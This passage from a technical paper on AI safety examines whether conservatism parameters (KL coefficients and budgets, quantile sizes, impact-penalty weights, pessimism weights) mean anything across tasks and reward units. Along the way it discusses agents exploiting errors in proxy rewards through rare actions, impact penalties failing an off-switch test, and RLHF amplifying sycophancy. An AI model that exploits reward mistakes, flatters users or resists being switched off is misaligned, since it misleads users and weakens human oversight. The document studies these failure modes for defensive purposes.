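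The best of the three thresholds tested was 0.2 with one goal tile, 0.5 with two and 0.8 with four. This is weak evidence that no threshold transfers, because the differences were small with two and four goal tiles. No tile had an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds allow the same tiles under the formal definition. The large difference with one goal tile therefore probably comes from how the agent was implemented.

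### A normalised coefficient still depends on the quality of the reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe the quality of a reward by its correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. They limit departure with the χ² divergence, which for a single decision is

χ²(π‖γ) = Σ π(a)²/γ(a) − 1

and which grows much faster than KL divergence when an agent makes a rare action common. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

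true gain ≥ (1/r)·( gain in score − √((1 − r²)·χ²) )

This suggests penalising the square root of the χ² divergence with a coefficient of σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Dividing the coefficient by σ removes the unit of reward and leaves √(1 − r²), which is about 0.44 when r = 0.9 and 0.87 when r = 0.5. This normalised coefficient can therefore stay fixed only if the reward is about equally reliable on both tasks.

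The same bound applies to a quantilizer. With uniform scores, it guarantees an improvement if r is above 0.72 at q = 0.2, or above 0.97 at q = 0.02. The agent may still improve at lower correlations. A designer can estimate r by having people judge the true value of a sample of base behaviour, though this won't reveal mistakes that almost never come up under the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gridworld and a language model. For the χ² penalties, they tried coefficients from 0.01σ to σ, and as low as 0.0001σ for the language model. Their main results use the best coefficient for each task and type of penalty, so they don't test a single fixed setting, and neither do the relative reachability experiments.

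In the pandemic and insulin simulations, none of the penalties on changes to the base policy's action probabilities reportedly produced a policy with higher true reward than the base. Small changes in insulin doses can add up to very different glucose levels, so a policy can stay close to the base at each step and still bring the patient to a dangerous level. Penalties on changes in how often the agent visits each state worked better. A coefficient or budget for single decisions may therefore not carry over to a long task, even when the reward is equally good.

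A tighter limit isn't always safer either. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains models to stay safe when someone later fine-tunes them for another purpose. It chooses β to reach a divergence that preserves helpfulness and keeps the policy's randomness roughly constant. Below a threshold, larger divergences led to higher safety rewards after the later fine-tuning, because a small budget left too little room to learn the more robust behaviour.

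### Carey's experiments with the same quantile sizes

Carey's three tasks come closest to a direct test of keeping q fixed. They are Mountain Car, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari game Video Pinball. In Hopper, the written reward is for leaning forward, while true performance depends on how far the robot moves and how long it stays up. In Video Pinball, the written reward is the game score, and true performance is the score minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers.

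The results cover quantile sizes of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although Carey's description of the methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

| Task | Demonstrations | Top 1% | Written reward as q falls | True performance compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 9 | rises | somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 38 | rises | much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
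| Video Pinball | 380 | 4 | no clear trend | somewhat worse |

The same values of q produced different patterns of results on different tasks. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward is never positive, so it didn't predict which task would go best. Carey points out that the agents are trained on only a sample of the base distribution and imitate it imperfectly. At q = 0.01, the Video Pinball agent had about four games to learn from, which is very little for a network that takes screen images as input.

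In the human demonstrations for Hopper, leaning forward correlated with better true performance. The 38 demonstrations in the top 1% by lean were therefore better ones to copy. This correlation and the larger dataset probably explain the success of q = 0.01 more than the value itself does.

### When each parameter can stay fixed

A quantile size q can stay fixed under any strictly increasing transformation of the action scores. It can also stay fixed on a new task if hidden harms are about as large relative to the differences in score as they were on the old task, the score distribution has a similar shape, and the agent makes about as many separate decisions. The new task also needs enough demonstrations for the top fraction q to be worth imitating.

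A KL budget ε can stay fixed when the reward changes only in unit and zero point. On a new task, the base model should be about as good as it was on the old one, and the designer should count nats the same way, per token or per response. An old budget is a reasonable starting point, since the planning algorithm SPO did well with similar budgets on robots and puzzles, and a KL target made models of different sizes easier to compare in the lie-detector study. But a policy can stay within a KL budget and still make a very rare action thousands of times as likely, so keeping risk the same also requires a similar limit on the worst hidden harm.

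A raw KL coefficient β can stay fixed across two tasks only if reward has the same unit on both and a nat of divergence should carry the same penalty on both. This is plausible when one reward model scores similar prompts for the same base model. Binary correctness rewards share a unit across tasks, but β still has to change if the base model's pass rates are very different and the designer wants the same success rate on both tasks after optimization.

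A normalised β can stay the same when the reward's unit changes, or under any order-preserving change if the designer uses ranks. It can be reused on a new task if the reward is about as well correlated with true value and the stakes are similar, since normalising hides differences in stakes. With standardised rewards, the distribution of scores should also have a similar shape, and with ranks, ties should be about as common.

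An impact penalty weight λ can be fixed across the narrowest range of tasks, because the units of reward and impact must both stay the same and a unit of impact must do about as much harm in each task. A weight of 2 points per kilogram of breakage might suit a robot that cleans a warehouse full of crates, but it would probably be much too low in a china shop, where a kilogram of breakage does more harm.

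## Which comparisons between parameters are meaningless

People also compare settings they didn't choose, such as β = 0.1 in one paper and β = 0.05 in another. Many of these comparisons depend on a unit that appears in neither paper.

One legitimate rewriting that makes a true claim about conservatism false is enough to show that the claim is meaningless, but showing that a claim is meaningful requires a proof that covers every legitimate rewriting.

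### Coefficients on different tasks

Comparing β = 0.1 on task A with β = 0.05 on task B doesn't show which agent is more conservative, because β depends on the units of reward. If we multiply task B's reward by 10, the same policy has β = 0.5. Task B then has the larger coefficient, although neither agent has changed.

Of two agents on the same task, the one with the larger coefficient can be the less cautious. Suppose one team records profit in dollars and uses β = 0.1, while another records it in cents and uses β = 5. The second team's coefficient is 0.05 in dollars, so its penalty per nat of KL divergence is half the first team's.

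The ratio between two values of β is meaningful if both apply to the same reward. If we multiply that reward by c, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.05 become 0.1c and 0.05c, and the first is still twice the second. The agent with the larger coefficient also still diverges no further from the base than the other, because the divergence of the optimal policy never rises as β rises.

The effect of doubling β depends on the scores and on the starting value of β, so doubling it doesn't necessarily make an agent twice as conservative. In the four-action example, going from β = 1 to β = 2 cuts the divergence to about a third, while going from 0.5 to 1 cuts it to about a half. Both statements are meaningful because they stay true if we rescale the scores and the coefficients together, but they describe only this set of scores.

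Comparing reward gained per nat requires a reward whose gaps are meaningful, even though the policies being compared require only a ranking. On the four actions, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 gains 1 point for 0.693 nats, or 1.44 points per nat. With q = 1/4 it gains 1.5 points for 1.386 nats, or 1.08 per nat. Changing the unit, such as from dollars to cents, keeps q = 1/2 ahead. But cubing the scores to 0, 1, 8 and 27, which preserves their ranking, puts q = 1/4 ahead, with 13.0 per nat against 12.3. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, has a similar example, in which a psychologist divides a test score by the subject's age. If the scores only rank people, an order-preserving change can reverse which of two people has the higher ratio.

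### Weights on different impact penalties

Turner and colleagues ran AUP, which penalizes changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals, with λ = 0.67. They ran relative reachability with λ = 0.2 in the same gridworlds. Both agents had the same main reward, so the unit of reward was the same. But the two values of λ still don't show that AUP was more than three times as strict, because each λ multiplies a different penalty.

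Comparing the penalty weights of attainable utility preservation (AUP) and relative reachability doesn't show which is more conservative, because each weight multiplies a different quantity. AUP's penalty is a share of what the agent could attain under a set of random rewards. If we write that share as a percentage, AUP's weight must fall from 0.67 to 0.0067 to keep the agent's behavior the same, and relative reachability then has the larger weight instead of AUP.

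A better choice of unit wouldn't make the coefficients comparable, because the two penalties can rank the same actions differently. A fair comparison has to be made for a specific action, with each penalty converted into points of reward. Suppose pushing a crate into a corner has a penalty of 0.25 under AUP and 0.5 under relative reachability, and the agents lose 0.17 and 0.10 points of reward respectively. AUP is then stricter about the crate. If blocking a door has penalties of 0.2 and 0.9, the same agents lose 0.13 and 0.18 points, so relative reachability is stricter about the door.

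Some penalties fail to prevent an action at any weight λ. Relative reachability penalizes only losses of reachability, so it failed the off-switch test, and a larger λ would not have helped. It also failed the conveyor-belt test, where the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt.

AUP passed both tests, but its larger weight doesn't explain the difference. When Turner and colleagues made AUP penalize only decreases, still with λ = 0.67, it failed the off-switch test too. When they replaced the stepwise baseline with one in which the agent had never acted, AUP put the vase back. They expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized increases as well as decreases, but they did not run that version.

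### A KL coefficient and a quantile size

Whether β = 0.1 and q = 0.05 take the agent equally far from the base depends on the reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a KL divergence from the base of log 20, or 3.00 nats, whatever the reward, but the divergence under a fixed β depends on the spread of the scores. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, it is σ²/(2β²), so β = 0.1 gives 3.00 nats only when σ is about 0.245.

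| Standard deviation σ | KL at β = 0.1 (nats) | Quantile size with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.245 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.0000037 |
| 1 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

For a given base distribution and shape of reward, a fixed quantile size and a fixed penalty coefficient β can give the same KL divergence from the base for at most one spread of the scores. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant c leaves the quantilizer's divergence unchanged, but the KL-penalized policy's divergence rises strictly with c unless all the scores are equal.

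The match also depends on which quantity the agents should have in common. The normal distribution needs a standard deviation of about 0.245 to give them the same divergence, but about 0.206 to give them the same expected score.

When answers are marked only right or wrong, a KL-penalized policy and a quantilizer can coincide exactly, but for a given β and q they do so at only one base pass rate. Setting β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 can produce the same policy if the base policy passes just under 5% of the time. If the base policy passes 0.1% of the time, β = 0.1 raises the pass rate to 96%, while q = 0.05 raises it to 2%.

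When the reward is a response's rank, β is a pure number like q, so one can be converted to the other. With continuous scores, β = 0.1 corresponds to q = 0.27 if we match the divergences, q = 0.20 if we match the mean ranks, and q = 0.10 if we match the largest factor by which either agent can multiply a response's probability. These values stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the original scores. A paper that uses one of these conversions still has to state which quantity it matches.

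### A quantile size and a number of nats

q = 0.1 corresponds to log 10, or about 2.30 nats, however the reward is rewritten, because the calculation doesn't use the reward. A quantilizer raises no action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q, so its expected log ratio is at most log(1/q). It equals log(1/q) if the cut-off falls exactly between two actions, because every action the quantilizer can choose is then 1/q times as likely as before.

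We can also compare the quantilizer with the best policy under a KL budget of log(1/q). The quantilizer's policy is within that budget, so for every reward, the best policy's expected score is at least as high as the quantilizer's.

The correspondence fails as a statement about safety. Suppose an action has a base probability g of one in a million, and it exploits a mistake in the reward. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer takes it with probability at most g/q, or 1 in 100,000. Under a KL budget ε, the earlier bound applies to the action's new probability p:

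p·log(p/g) + (1 − p)·log( (1 − p)/(1 − g) ) ≤ ε

At p = 0.2, the first term of the KL divergence is 0.2·log(200,000), or 2.44, and the second is about −0.18. The total is 2.26 nats, which is within a budget of 2.30. This budget allows p up to 0.203, about 203,000 times the base probability, while the quantilizer can raise that probability by a factor of at most 10.

The agent reaches this limit if the rare action has the highest score and all the others tie. A lead of a thousandth of a point is enough, because rescaling the reward doesn't change which policy is best within a KL budget. Other rewards increase the rare action's probability less. With normally distributed scores, a one-in-a-million action that scores 4.75 standard deviations above the mean reaches a probability of about 0.27%, which is still 270 times the quantilizer's limit.

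*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deployed model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure rate poses a large risk. At that rate, the base model would fail about 1,000 times in a billion queries. The quantilizer could fail up to 10,000 times, and the agent with the matching KL budget up to 203 million times.

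To give the same protection, a KL budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats, which is small enough to hold this action to 1 in 100,000 whatever its score. If the reward is sub-Gaussian, the agent could then gain at most about 0.005 standard deviations, too little to justify the training. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 puts the same limit on the rare action and gains about 1.75 standard deviations on normally distributed scores.

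Best-of-10 sampling shows the same gap between divergence and protection. It can choose an action only if at least one of its ten draws produces that action, so it also raises no probability by a factor of more than 10. But it diverges by at most 1.40 nats, compared with the quantilizer's 2.30. Mroueh instead matches best-of-n with a KL budget of log n, and bounds the divergence between the two policies when every score lies between −M and M. The bound is

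√(2π)·(M/β)·(exp(2M/β) − 1)/√n

where β is the coefficient that the budget produces. The reward's unit cancels in M/β, so the bound survives a change of unit. However, it says little unless M/β is small or n is enormous. With M/β = 3 and n = 10, it allows the two policies to differ by more than 900 nats.

### Opposite conventions for β

Increasing a parameter can have opposite effects in two papers, even if they use the same symbol, reward and base. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the KL divergence by β, so a larger β means more caution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies it by 1/β, so the optimal policy is proportional to γ·exp(βr) and a larger β means less caution. Mroueh uses both forms in neighbouring formulas, with β multiplying the reward in the penalty problem and a different symbol dividing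 it in the budget problem.

On the four actions with scores 0 to 3, β = 0.1 makes the agent pick D 99.995% of the time under the first convention and 29% of the time under the second, barely more than the base. The divergences are 1.386 and 0.006 nats. Testing the software at a very small β would reveal a mix-up, because the agent should ignore the base almost completely under the first convention and hardly move from it under the second. The two conventions agree at β = 1, so a test there would miss the error.

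The convention for β can also reverse the reading of a theorem. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They prove that if endorsement has a positive covariance with reward under the base model, training increases endorsement for every sufficiently small β. In their notation, a small β means weak optimisation. A reader who takes β to be the penalty per nat of KL divergence would read the theorem as a claim about strong optimisation, where the result can fail. The paper shows that as optimisation gets stronger, a few rare responses with very high rewards can dominate and reverse the effect.

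Zhao and colleagues also apply a penalty of 1/β per nat. They use β again for the strength of a separate tilt towards low-reward outputs, which they sample so that training can make them less likely. Readers looking up β in such a paper have to check which formula it belongs to.

KL budgets can't be compared directly unless they use the same logarithm base and are both per response or both per token. A total of 4 nats per response is a larger departure than 0.02 nats per token if responses have 100 tokens, but a smaller one if they have 500. Base-2 logarithms give the divergence in bits, and 2.30 nats equals 3.32 bits.

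### Pessimism parameters

A pessimistic agent lowers the score of an action when it is unsure how much reward the action will bring. The parameter that controls the size of this reduction may be a pure number or have a unit, depending on how the agent measures uncertainty. The table shows how to adjust each parameter if all rewards are multiplied by ten.

| How the agent scores or accepts an action | Parameter | Unit | Adjustment |
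|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus k standard deviations of its reward | k | none | none |
| Average reward in the worst fraction α of cases | α | none | none |
| −(1/θ)·log E[exp(−θr)] | θ | 1/reward | divide by 10 |
| Mean minus w times the variance of its reward | w | 1/reward | divide by 10 |
| Mean minus λ times a measure of uncertainty without a unit | λ | reward | multiply by 10 |
| Accept if expected reward is at least τ | τ | reward | multiply by 10 |

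The average over the worst cases is Expected Shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The third rule applies an exponential utility function with risk aversion θ. The aspiration threshold τ is the only parameter in the table that also has to change if the designer changes the reward's zero point.

Suppose action X has a normally distributed reward with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and action Y always gives a reward of 1.6. An agent that subtracts w = 0.5 times the variance from the mean scores X at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it prefers Y. If we divide every reward by 10, the variance of X falls to 0.01, so X scores 0.195 and Y scores 0.16, and the agent prefers X with the same w. An agent that uses the exponential rule with θ = 1 makes the same switch, because for normal rewards that rule subtracts θ/2 times the variance. An agent that subtracts 0.5 standard deviations prefers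 Y in both units.

The statement that k = 2 is more pessimistic than k = 1 therefore still holds when the reward unit changes on either of two tasks, but the same statement about w or θ does not. Neither k nor α is invariant under every strictly increasing transformation of the rewards, because means and standard deviations depend on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

Sun and colleagues compare several of these rules for language models. One rule trains five reward models and subtracts α times the variance of their scores, with α = 0.5 taken from the paper that introduced the method. This α is the w in the table, so its unit is 1/reward. Reusing the value is partly justified because Bradley–Terry training gives all these reward models scores in log odds. But a weight that suits one dataset may be too strong for another where labellers agree more often.

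On a benchmark that checks whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the variance rule scored 84.0%, while the plain average of the five models, which is the same rule with α = 0, scored 84.8%. Dividing all the rewards by 100 and leaving α at 0.5 would make the penalty almost vanish, and the accuracy should move towards 84.8%. The 84.0% therefore applies only to one combination of weight and reward scale, and is a poor basis for judging variance penalties in general.

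Another rule takes the lowest of the five scores. It has no weight to set, and its ranking of responses doesn't change under any strictly increasing transformation applied equally to all five models. But each Bradley–Terry model has its own arbitrary zero for each prompt. Suppose two models give response X scores of 1 and 3, and response Y scores of 2 and 1.5. The lowest scores are 1 for X and 1.5 for Y, so Y ranks higher. Adding 2 to all of the first model's scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts, but the lowest scores are now 3 for X and 1.5 for Y, so X ranks higher. The minimum and variance of the scores have a clear meaning only once the models share a common zero, such as a mean of zero on each prompt.

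Sun and colleagues propose a single model that predicts a normal distribution of reward for each response. They measure a response's uncertainty u by how much its distribution overlaps with those of other responses. The overlap lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change if all the means and standard deviations grow tenfold. The agent receives r − λ·u, and because u is a pure number, λ is in units of reward. During training, the software computes u from the most recent responses. The same response can therefore get a different penalty later in the run, even with λ and the reward model unchanged, because the policy now produces different responses to compare it with.

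### What a paper has to report

Researchers can often repair a meaningless comparison by adding what it leaves out. In *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, Dzhafarov argues that any logically unambiguous statement that fails the invariance test has an equivalent version that passes, which writes out the constants whose values change with the unit. On this view, "β = 0.1" is incomplete rather than nonsense, and a paper can complete it by stating the scale of the reward.

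Dzhafarov still gives invariance a role in checking whether one statement follows from others. Physicists can show that a formula doesn't follow from a set of laws if its units can't be balanced using only the constants in those laws. Similarly, nobody can derive a divergence from β alone, because β contains a unit of reward and a divergence doesn't. The derivation needs another quantity in the same unit, such as σ, to cancel that unit.

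For other people to compare a conservatism setting with their own, a paper should report the following:

- **Base distribution.** Name the exact model or policy, the prompts or starting states, and any sampling temperature. If the base changes during training, give the divergence from the original one as well.
- **Realised KL.** Give the divergence of the trained policy, its direction, and whether it is a total per response or an average per token. For a per-token figure, include the average response length.
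- **Reward spread under the base.** Give the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, along with some high percentiles, since rare high scores can make the standard deviation misleading.
- **Normalisation.** State whether the software divides the reward by a standard deviation or replaces it with ranks, over which group of responses it does so, and whether it subtracts the KL penalty before or after.
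- **Convention.** Write out the objective, so that readers can see whether β multiplies the divergence or the reward.

For example, a paper might report a penalty of β = 0.1 per nat of KL, measured per response, on a raw reward whose standard deviation σ within each prompt is 0.25 under the base policy, with a realised KL of 2.8 nats. A reader can then calculate that σ/β is 2.5 and that the small-tilt approximation predicts 3.1 nats, which is roughly what the trained policy reached. If another team multiplies the reward by 10, it will report β = 1 and σ = 2.5, and σ/β will still be 2.5. Papers on impact penalties also need to give the unit of impact and the baseline.

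Even a complete report of this kind doesn't show the degree of protection against rare actions, which is where a quantile size differs from a KL budget. A paper could also report the largest log ratio log(π/γ) among responses sampled from the trained policy. If training had raised the probability of a failure from one in a million to 20%, that failure would have a log ratio of about 12.2 and appear in about one sample in five.
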